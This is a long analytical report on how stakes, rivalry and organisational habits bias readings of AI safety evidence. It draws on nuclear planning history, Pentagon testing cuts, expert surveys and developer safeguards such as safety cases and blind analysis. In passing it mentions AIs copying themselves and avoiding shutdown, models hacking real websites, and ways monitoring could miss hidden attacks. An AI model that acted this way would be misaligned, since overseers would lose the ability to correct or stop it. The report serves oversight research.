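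Eden attributes the omission to what she calls an organisational frame, an organisation's settled view of which problems matter and how to solve them. Military planners had concentrated on precision bombing since before the Second World War, which required knowing how much blast would destroy a particular target. They became good at predicting blast, so they had better methods and more experts for the next study of blast than for the first serious study of fire. Some researchers tried to model fire, but uncertainty and resistance within the organisations slowed them, according to Atomic Archive's *Whole World on Fire*. Fire predictions nearly entered the war plans in the early 1990s.

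This differs from motivated reasoning because it doesn't require anyone to want the wrong answer. The omission understated the power of America's own weapons, whereas people who wanted to feel strong would be expected to overstate it. However, Bakich notes in a review of the book that the government bought far more weapons than it would otherwise have "needed". A military service that wanted a larger arsenal therefore had a reason not to correct the mistake, even if that reason did not cause the mistake.

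Leaving out fire was also a cautious choice for planners who had to be certain of destroying a target, because fires might not occur. But an estimate of how many people a war would kill should include fire, and is too optimistic without it. AI evaluators can make the same mistake if they reuse a result for a question it was not meant to answer. For example, a test that gives a cautious estimate of a model's usefulness to soldiers may seriously understate how much harm the model could do.

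In Physics Today's *Whole World on Fire*, a reviewer who had worked on the subject since 1980 accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy. That seems unfair, because her main explanation doesn't require one. The lack of a comparison with other countries is a more serious weakness. Eden acknowledged in *Response to My Critics* that she had not searched British archives, and that the Soviet side remained unclear after her conversations with a few retired Russian generals. Her explanation would be stronger if a country with a different history of bombing had counted fire damage from the start.

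### Overestimating a rival

Rivals hide their progress, so evidence about them is often as ambiguous as evidence about safety. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union led the US in missiles, but this "missile gap" did not exist. The US Air Force and the Gaither Committee, a government advisory panel, had both produced exaggerated estimates. The CIA's figures implied a clear American lead, but even they were far above the true Soviet total.

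A similar "bomber gap" had appeared a few years earlier. In 1956 an American spy plane photographed the bombers at one Soviet airbase, and analysts extrapolated from the count to estimate the size of the whole fleet, but the whole fleet was at that base. The United States responded to such estimates by building up its own fleet to a peak of more than 2,500 bombers. By 1960 further flights had shown that the gap did not exist.

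The Air Force stood to gain missiles and bombers from a high estimate, and its estimate was higher than the CIA's, as motivated reasoning would predict. The CIA also guessed too high, though it had less to gain. Its analysts may have thought it worse to miss a real threat than to report a false one.

An exaggerated rival can lead to a dangerous release even if everyone reads the safety evidence correctly. The deployment rule treated holding back as worth zero. Suppose instead that waiting brings a chance *r* that a rival takes the lead, that this would cause a loss *L*, and that releasing the system prevents it. Release is then worthwhile when

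*p* < (*B* + *rL*) / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* at 1, *C* at 49 and *L* at 10, the limit is 4% if the rival's chance of taking the lead, *r*, is 10%, and 14% if *r* is 60%. A system with a 9.5% chance of being dangerous would exceed the first limit but not the second. The error would be in *r*, which a safety reviewer would not think to check.

Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct. A government usually classifies its estimate of a rival, and often its own test results too, so there may be no outside reader to review them as METR reviewed Anthropic's reports. Officials can also easily imagine losing a war, but they may struggle to imagine an accident of a kind that has never happened.

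### Speed in American military AI

In January 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy in a memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race and told officials that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, so he may have meant agreement between offices as well as models that behave as intended.

Hegseth wanted the armed forces to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board with the power to waive requirements not set by law. He also ordered measurements of how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but did not order a comparable count of failures. Thirty days is a short time to resolve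 an unclear result; by comparison, the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months.

This is clear evidence that officials use rivalry to justify accepting more risk. Hegseth conceded that imperfect alignment is risky and argued only that delay is riskier. He gave no figure for either risk, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The evidence that he also saw less risk is much weaker. He wrote, without citing any tests, that commercial models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day", but that may just be enthusiasm.

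Leaders who knowingly accept more risk could still underestimate it. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks". He promised a "wartime approach to people and policies" that got in the way. Staff who expect their superiors to treat them as obstacles may report fewer problems, and leaders would then underestimate the risk they had accepted. The speech is a reason to expect this, but not evidence that it has happened.

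The government can also put pressure on its suppliers. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz discuss the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. The dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model, not about a particular safety result. But other developers may conclude that they could lose business by calling a military use unsafe, which would add a profit incentive to the military incentive to read ambiguous safety evidence optimistically.

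An experiment could test whether rivalry changes how military evaluators read safety evidence or only how much risk they accept. Researchers could give evaluators the same test results and tell a random half that a rival was about to field a similar system. Each evaluator would estimate the chance of a serious failure and then decide whether to field the system. If the news changed their decisions but not their estimates, rivalry would be making them accept more risk. Lower estimates would mean that it was making them read the results more optimistically.

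### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office that oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported.

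The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) includes these counts of authorised civilian posts:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
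| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office regained some posts within months, mostly in space and cyber. It also reduced the number of weapon programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Before the staffing cut, it oversaw about three programmes per civilian post. With 173 programmes, the ratio would have been nearly six just after the staffing cut and just under four in January 2026.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Some staff had to oversee weapons outside their expertise, and a halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff warned that weapons might now reach troops with undocumented faults. They have a reason to stress the danger, since their office has lost most of its posts, but the figures support their complaint about workload.

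The Pentagon's oversight was most limited for the programmes it was trying to move fastest. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route in February 2026. Staff told GAO they feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid realistic tests.

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth justified the cut by saying that redundant work slowed the delivery of weapons. He did not cite a rival as a reason. The order also applied to weapons of all kinds, so it is only indirect evidence about rivalry and AI.

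The cut could still lead officials to read test results optimistically, even without changing anyone's motives. If weaker oversight lets more dangerous systems pass their tests, officials who trust a pass as much as before will underestimate the danger.

By 31 July 2026 the test office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, leaving outsiders with less to read. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, sent Hegseth a letter asking him to restore the reports and explain the decision (U.S. Senate, 2026). The need to protect secrets does not obviously explain it, since the reports were unclassified. The Pentagon has defended the staff cuts as a way to save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

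### Military reasons for caution

Armed forces also have strong reasons to reject unreliable weapons, since a weapon that fails can kill its users or lose a battle. Rivalry can strengthen those reasons, because an enemy will look for ways to make a weapon fail. A Department of Defense directive, last revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons be shown to be reliable and effective "under realistic conditions", which puts the burden of proof on those who want to use them. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

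In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. He justified faster adoption partly by citing the progress of competitors, who he said used AI with little regard for human oversight. But he required military AI to be reliable and controllable, and ordered standard methods for testing it. He also told the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, which could help prevent another imaginary gap.

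Readers have interpreted this mixture differently. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from caution to speed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious government than before. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, but warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The test office's loss of staff makes that warning more serious.

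A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to warn against revising the directive too quickly. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. In the same month the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive already contained that phrase, but a defence secretary could not change the requirement on his own if it were law.

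In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). For example, an officer who has to approve 60 targets in an hour has one minute for each. If planners count every approval as an independent check, they will overestimate the protection it gives.

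The people who would suffer from a failure may judge a weapon's safety better than those who approve it from a distance. After the Nimrod accident, Air Chief Marshal Sir Clive Loader, who headed the air force's operational command, argued that any review of the safety case had to involve air and ground crews. He wrote that they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had "the greatest personal interest" in its safety. Almost none of them had known that the original safety case existed. Crews can notice a fuel leak or a rifle that jams, but their experience would help less with an AI system that works well in daily use and fails only in conditions nobody has yet encountered.

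## Surveys of people who gain or lose by a finding of risk

If a stake in AI makes people underrate its dangers, employees of AI companies should worry less about them than academics who know the same technology. Surveys can show whether they do, but not why.

### Company and university researchers

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 American AI experts between August and October 2024, whom they found through the programmes of 21 conferences. In mid-2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers from around the world. About 7.6% started the survey, and 4,260 people (4.3%) gave usable answers. Both surveys compared people in companies with people in universities. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s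 next 20 years* gives the first row of this table:

| Answer | Companies | Universities | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the US positively over 20 years | 63% | 55% | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 43% | 47% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
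| Hype is my main worry about AI | 7% | 4% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| The environment is my main worry about AI | 0% | 2% | O’Donovan and colleagues |

Company staff were only a little more hopeful about AI in general than university experts. The gap between men and women was much larger, with 63% of the male experts expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Company and university experts differed most in their views of the companies themselves. Company staff may defend their employer more readily than their technology, or they may know about precautions that outsiders cannot see.

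The question about permission is a useful test because AI companies save money if they can train on public material freely. Company researchers and academics differed only slightly on it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Company researchers also worried more about hype, a concern that does not help to sell AI. Hardly any of them named the environment, an awkward subject for firms with large data centres, but it made up only 1.3% of all answers. They were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, the closest item in the survey to a question about whether the danger is exaggerated.

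Both surveys group all companies together, and many of these respondents probably work for firms that use AI rather than build the most advanced models. The fieldwork is also more than two years old.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, added safety researchers to the comparison. Field invited 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. They rated their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

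| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff agreed slightly more than academics with the first statement but less with the other three, which would all suit a developer. The averages imply that only about 14 industry staff and seven safety researchers answered, so a gap between industry and academia smaller than roughly 0.7 points could be due to chance. The safety researchers do stand out on the first three statements, but most of them came from the fellowship that funded the study, and people who choose safety research have usually decided beforehand that the risks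 are serious.

### The public compared with experts

Most members of the public have no job in AI to protect. Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 20% of experts. The public sample was 5,410 people. According to Pew's *Methodology* (2025), 91% of the panel members it approached took part, but the rate is 3% when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it.

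In a second survey, which asked a more precise question, the public looked less worried than experts rather than more. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. "Major harm to humans" may mean lost jobs or human extinction, depending on the reader, whereas 50 deaths is a fairly low threshold to anyone who has thought about power grid failures.

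Most of the superforecasters do not depend on AI for a living, so if a stake in AI had made the experts complacent, the superforecasters should have given a higher figure. They did, by eight points, but a gap that small could easily have another cause.

### Sceptics and worried forecasters

People with no commercial interest in the answer can still disagree widely about AI risk. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from a project with 22 people who disagreed about this risk. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. Both groups read each other's arguments and tried to find questions about the years before 2030 whose answers would change their minds.

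Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups mostly agreed about the near future and understood each other's arguments. They disagreed about what would happen after 2030, and about more general matters such as how quickly the world changes and how much evidence a claim of unprecedented danger requires.

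Honest readers with such different starting points will draw different conclusions from the same result. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Someone who began with a 20% estimate of catastrophe should move to 71%, but someone who began at 0.12% should move only to 1.2%. The second reader might look biased to the first, although both have used the evidence correctly.

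The project therefore weakens the assumption that low estimates of risk must be motivated by money. It does not rule out other biases, since forecasters can be proud of their caution and safety experts of their foresight. It could not measure how much such pride mattered, because it had 22 participants and the institute did not assign their stakes at random.

Field's survey also suggests that views on AI risk vary with background knowledge. Only 15% of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who were less familiar with the term. Reading the literature may change people's minds, or perhaps only worried people read it. Field asked respondents to read one short article, and it barely changed their views.

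### Incentives on the other side

A critic who suspects AI executives of believing what pays them should also ask whether people who warn about AI do the same. If a safety organisation's staff concluded that the danger was small, donors might leave, and the staff could lose their jobs and their standing among colleagues. Funders would have to admit that they had backed the wrong cause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, has paid its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year.

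Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected the group's funders, who had supported campaigns about existential risk, of influencing how it framed such questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. That answers the charge that one loaded phrase created the result, but all four versions still prompted people to think about extinction. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their main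 worry in their own words, only 3.4% named existential risk. The two findings are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

Survey results also depend heavily on who takes part. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people invited to a 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One commenter objected that the organisers had selected people with similar beliefs, and the organisers accepted this as fair for such an event. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) gave a median of about 50% before the event, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Probably few of that audience earned a living from AI safety, so people interested in the subject can give high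 estimates even when their income doesn't depend on it.

Developers can also gain from alarm, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Anthropic's planned share sale, for example, gave it a reason to prefer a high estimate of how fast AI was accelerating its research. But investors also want the system to be under control, so the profit motive should push a developer to exaggerate what its models can do and play down the chance that they will escape control.

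Those two claims are hard to combine, because most experts think faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's answer was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Ignoring any middle path, someone who put the chance of rapid progress at 20% would estimate the overall risk at roughly 3.6%. If a developer's boast persuaded them to raise that 20% to 80%, their estimate of the risk would rise to 8.4%, unless the developer also claimed to have made safety much easier.

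### How much each side stands to gain

Defenders of the incentive argument reply that the financial stakes are very unequal. A 0.1% share of a company worth $500 billion is worth $500 million, which is more than 800 years of Yudkowsky's salary. Power is also unequal, because a developer can release a model and controls most of the evidence about it, whereas a safety organisation can only try to persuade others. An exaggerated warning may waste money and delay useful products, but it cannot put a dangerous system into use.

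A person's incentive depends less on total pay than on what they would lose by changing their mind. Suppose an engineer earns $900,000 at an AI company and could earn $800,000 elsewhere, while a specialist in extinction risk earns $200,000 and could earn only $80,000 in another field. The engineer would lose 11% of their income by leaving, and the specialist would lose 60%. Unvested shares, which the engineer would forfeit by leaving, could reverse the comparison. Many safety researchers have technical skills that AI companies would pay more for, so not all of them would lose income.

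Some people on both sides held their views before they earned money from them. Yudkowsky was trying to speed up AI until about 2001, when he told his main backer that safety might be a serious problem. He has also said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. Matthew Barnett publicly disputed arguments about AI risk for some time before he co-founded a company that aims to automate work with AI. These histories make it less likely that pay created the original beliefs. They are weaker evidence about whether pay later made the beliefs harder to drop. People can also come to favour a side with no money at stake, as Spamann's law students did within an hour.

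Some insiders also state high risks despite their interests. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leading AI researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. It also reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", resigned. Statements are better evidence of sincerity when people give up a job to make them than when they earn a bonus for them. However, researchers may risk little by giving a high estimate at a company that presents itself as unusually worried about safety, and someone who resigns in public may gain a large audience.

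### What insiders knew about the pace

People with a stake may also have better information. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. He found that company leaders came closest, though they slightly overestimated the pace of progress. Other AI experts underestimated it, and superforecasters and the public did worse, expecting far too little progress. Many people had discounted the leaders' forecasts because leaders gain from predictions of rapid progress.

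The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results support the same conclusion. *Introducing LEAP* covers the first three rounds of its expert survey in 2025. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2030, but models had reached 94% on it by September 2026. Company leaders made much bolder predictions, though some were wrong. Elon Musk, for example, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

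The public expected slower progress than experts or superforecasters did. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2037, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2028 for the median superforecaster.

Leaders may have done well because they could see unreleased models and spending plans. Ordinary industry staff were less bold. *Introducing LEAP* compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on each question about progress, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, too few to reveal much about frontier developers.

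Expertise does not always make forecasts more accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that domain experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall.

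A good record of predicting the pace of AI progress is only limited evidence of good judgement about its dangers, on which forecasters get far less feedback. A leader may know how capable next year's model will be without knowing whether it will behave safely.

### Three explanations for the same gap

If a survey did find that frontier developers' staff put the risk much lower than academics do, the job may have changed their beliefs. Or people who already thought the risk was low may have been more willing to take the job. Technical knowledge may also have both reassured them and made a developer want to hire them. Only the first explanation would mean that the stake had biased anyone.

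Small differences in who takes which job are enough to produce the gaps in actual surveys, even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI experts, 590 expect AI to affect their country positively. If 53% of these hopeful experts and 45% of the rest join companies, while everyone else joins a university, about 63% of company staff and 55% of academics will be hopeful. Pew found the same percentages.

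Asking people about their education or experience would help only partly, because two people with the same degree may know different things about a model's faults. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people before and after they change jobs. If people who join a developer already gave low estimates of risk beforehand, that would suggest selection. If their estimates fell after they joined, the cause could be either their financial stake or new knowledge, since new employees gain shares and access to confidential results at about the same time.

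A better comparison would be between people with the same access to evidence but different stakes. For example, a developer could show its confidential evidence to its own staff and to academics who would gain nothing from a release, then ask both groups for private estimates of the risk. Suppose the staff's estimates before joining were similar to the academics' before seeing the evidence, but the staff now gave much lower ones. Differences in knowledge or in who joins the developer would not explain that gap well. If the academics' estimates instead fell to match the staff's, that would be good evidence that the staff's estimates had been lower because they knew more.

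## Safeguards inside the developer

A developer can guard against optimistic readings without first showing that its staff are biased. One simple method is to decide what a result will mean before anyone has seen it.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Capability thresholds make it harder to raise the limit on acceptable risk, because a company that has published a threshold cannot move it unnoticed.

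Thresholds work best when a developer that cannot rule out a capability acts as if the model has it. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its lower safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for stricter ones. This put the burden of proof on those who thought the model was safe, just as it was normally on those who thought a shuttle was safe to launch.

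Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025. It could no longer make a strong case that its newest model posed little risk from chemical and biological weapons, so it added filters against dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not establish that they could help someone make a weapon. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

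The precaution taken in 2025 was feasible, but the next level of safeguards might have required protection against the best state-backed hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers impossible at present. Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the company's new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring a model over the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track.

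Because the limit was fixed, the main thing staff could adjust was the estimate of danger. Karnofsky does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements. His account is unusually direct evidence of the pressure, but he gave it while arguing to change the policy that caused that pressure.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the two versions for GovAI, a research organisation. These are some of the main changes:

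| | Earlier policy | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If required safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless competitors lack similar safeguards | No commitment to pause |
| Protection against theft by hostile states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated research | A model can do the whole job of a junior remote researcher | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
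| Public account of risk | Mainly reports on individual models | Report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | Published list of specific but non-binding goals |

The existing safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic removed its lower research threshold and now uses the one it had previously set for a more advanced level of capability. It made this change in the same month that it placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" around the lower threshold. The timing could suggest that Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it, but Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year.

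He argues that staff will find it easier to be honest in risk reports if an unwelcome conclusion does not trigger an unreasonable penalty. Later events fit his prediction. In August Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings, and in November it said it had met the new research threshold. But its models had hacked real websites in the meantime, which gave it other reasons to be candid. An admission is also less useful if it leads to fewer safeguards.

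Critics commented on Karnofsky's post that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal, and that his earlier writing had discussed exceptions for when competitors did not cooperate. One commenter was surprised that so few people had mentioned Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage.

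Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, prefers an open change to a quietly broken promise, but says that Anthropic now relies on arguments it finds reasonable itself. This leaves more room for motivated reasoning, because the people who want to continue also judge the case for continuing. Version 3 requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is highly capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, and on balance prefer honesty about that to a promise it would not keep.

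### Weaker promises across the industry

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. OpenAI's policy now lets it adjust requirements according to what competitors do. Sabina Nong, who led the Index's evidence collection, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Google DeepMind and Meta had voided their pledges entirely.

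Companies that loosen their safety commitments mostly cite competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive's comment that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. A company can make these arguments for accepting more risk without misreading any evidence. But a safety threshold protects against bias only if the company keeps it after seeing an inconvenient result.

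Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. This could have affected the reviewers' grades, but the policies are public, so readers can check the changes. The institute also found that companies rarely state their thresholds as numbers. Staff can reinterpret a vague threshold without changing its wording, which is harder to detect than a revised policy.

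### Safety cases with appointed critics

A developer has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and it may write a safety case to argue that they are. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call this "an example of motivated reasoning", because the developer may be trying to demonstrate that its system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. They would let the developer make its strongest argument and appoint other people to attack it, like the defence and prosecution in court. This protects against the tendency to notice mainly the arguments for one's own side.

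The critics look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undo a claim. Barrett and colleagues examined part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It depends on the company being able to discover a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days, which in turn requires three things:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
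- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- The company takes the system offline within one day of learning that it is no longer safe.

One defeater for the first claim is that attackers try to stay hidden. One for the third is that executives might hesitate to switch off a profitable system, even if the company had successfully rehearsed doing so. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim. Under this rule, BAE Systems could not have handed over the Nimrod safety case with 40% of the risks still unresolved.

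Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism for a safety argument. The people who wrote the argument criticize it first, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Coworkers who did not work on it then do the same, followed by outsiders.

The seven-day argument has seven components. Each of the three claims needs good evidence and a good reason to think that the evidence supports it, and the three claims together have to be enough to support the conclusion. If each component has probability *p* of being sound and they are independent, the chance that all seven are sound is *p*⁷. Setting this to 95% gives

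*p* = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993.

The company would therefore need 99.3% confidence in every component. If it had 95% confidence in each, its confidence in the whole would be only 70%. A complete safety case has many more components, and with 50, the company would need 99.9% confidence in each to reach the same 95% overall.

Components are rarely independent, however. The same team and budget may support both monitoring and shutdown, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where this is true of all seven, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the calculation penalises thoroughness, because adding any uncertain claim lowers the total. A developer that wanted a high figure could get one by leaving its assumptions unstated, which is another reason to have critics look for them.

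They also tried to estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold, using 50 simulated experts that all ran on the same small OpenAI model. The panel gave a 66% chance that evaluators under pressure would bias their choice of tasks. Its answers varied little between runs, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, since the simulated experts are likely to share the model's mistakes.

There is less evidence that appointed critics improve the final judgement. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One participant said this was partly because the reviewers had no wish to confirm that the system was safe. The later outside review of DeepMind's safety case also found gaps, but neither case had a comparison group. Barrett and colleagues expect the biases of authors and critics to at least partly cancel out. That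 is less likely if the critics are junior employees who depend on the authors' goodwill.

Appointed critics may also be less effective than people who actually disagree. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups had more original ideas when they faced a real dissenter than when someone played devil's advocate. A developer could therefore choose a critic who already doubts the safety case.

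### Hiding the result during the analysis

Some physicists hide their results from themselves until they have decided how to analyse the data. Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter recommended this method, called blind analysis, to other sciences in *Hide results to seek the truth* (2015). In one version, a computer adds a secret number to the measurements. The team corrects errors and decides which data to exclude, then removes the number and publishes whatever result appears. This keeps the team from searching harder for mistakes when a result is unwelcome, since they don't yet know what the result is.

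An AI developer could mix transcripts from a new model, its predecessor and a model deliberately trained to misbehave, with the labels identifying each model removed. Reviewers would decide which transcripts showed sabotage before learning which model had produced them. Engineers could also decide which test runs had broken without seeing the scores.

Medical trials provide good evidence that this kind of blinding reduces bias. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) examined 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment patients had received and others did not. On average, those who knew exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's benefit, by 36%, even though they classified only about 3% of patients differently. Both groups judged outcomes in the same trials, so differences between the drugs cannot explain the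 gap. A safety team could distort its results by a similar amount if it reclassified a few strange transcripts.

Before running a test, teams can also write down how they will interpret the results. Anthropic could have decided in advance which answers to its staff survey would prompt follow-up questions, and applied that rule to reassuring answers too. Heart disease research provides some evidence for committing in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. The standard of ordinary care and other things also changed over that period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

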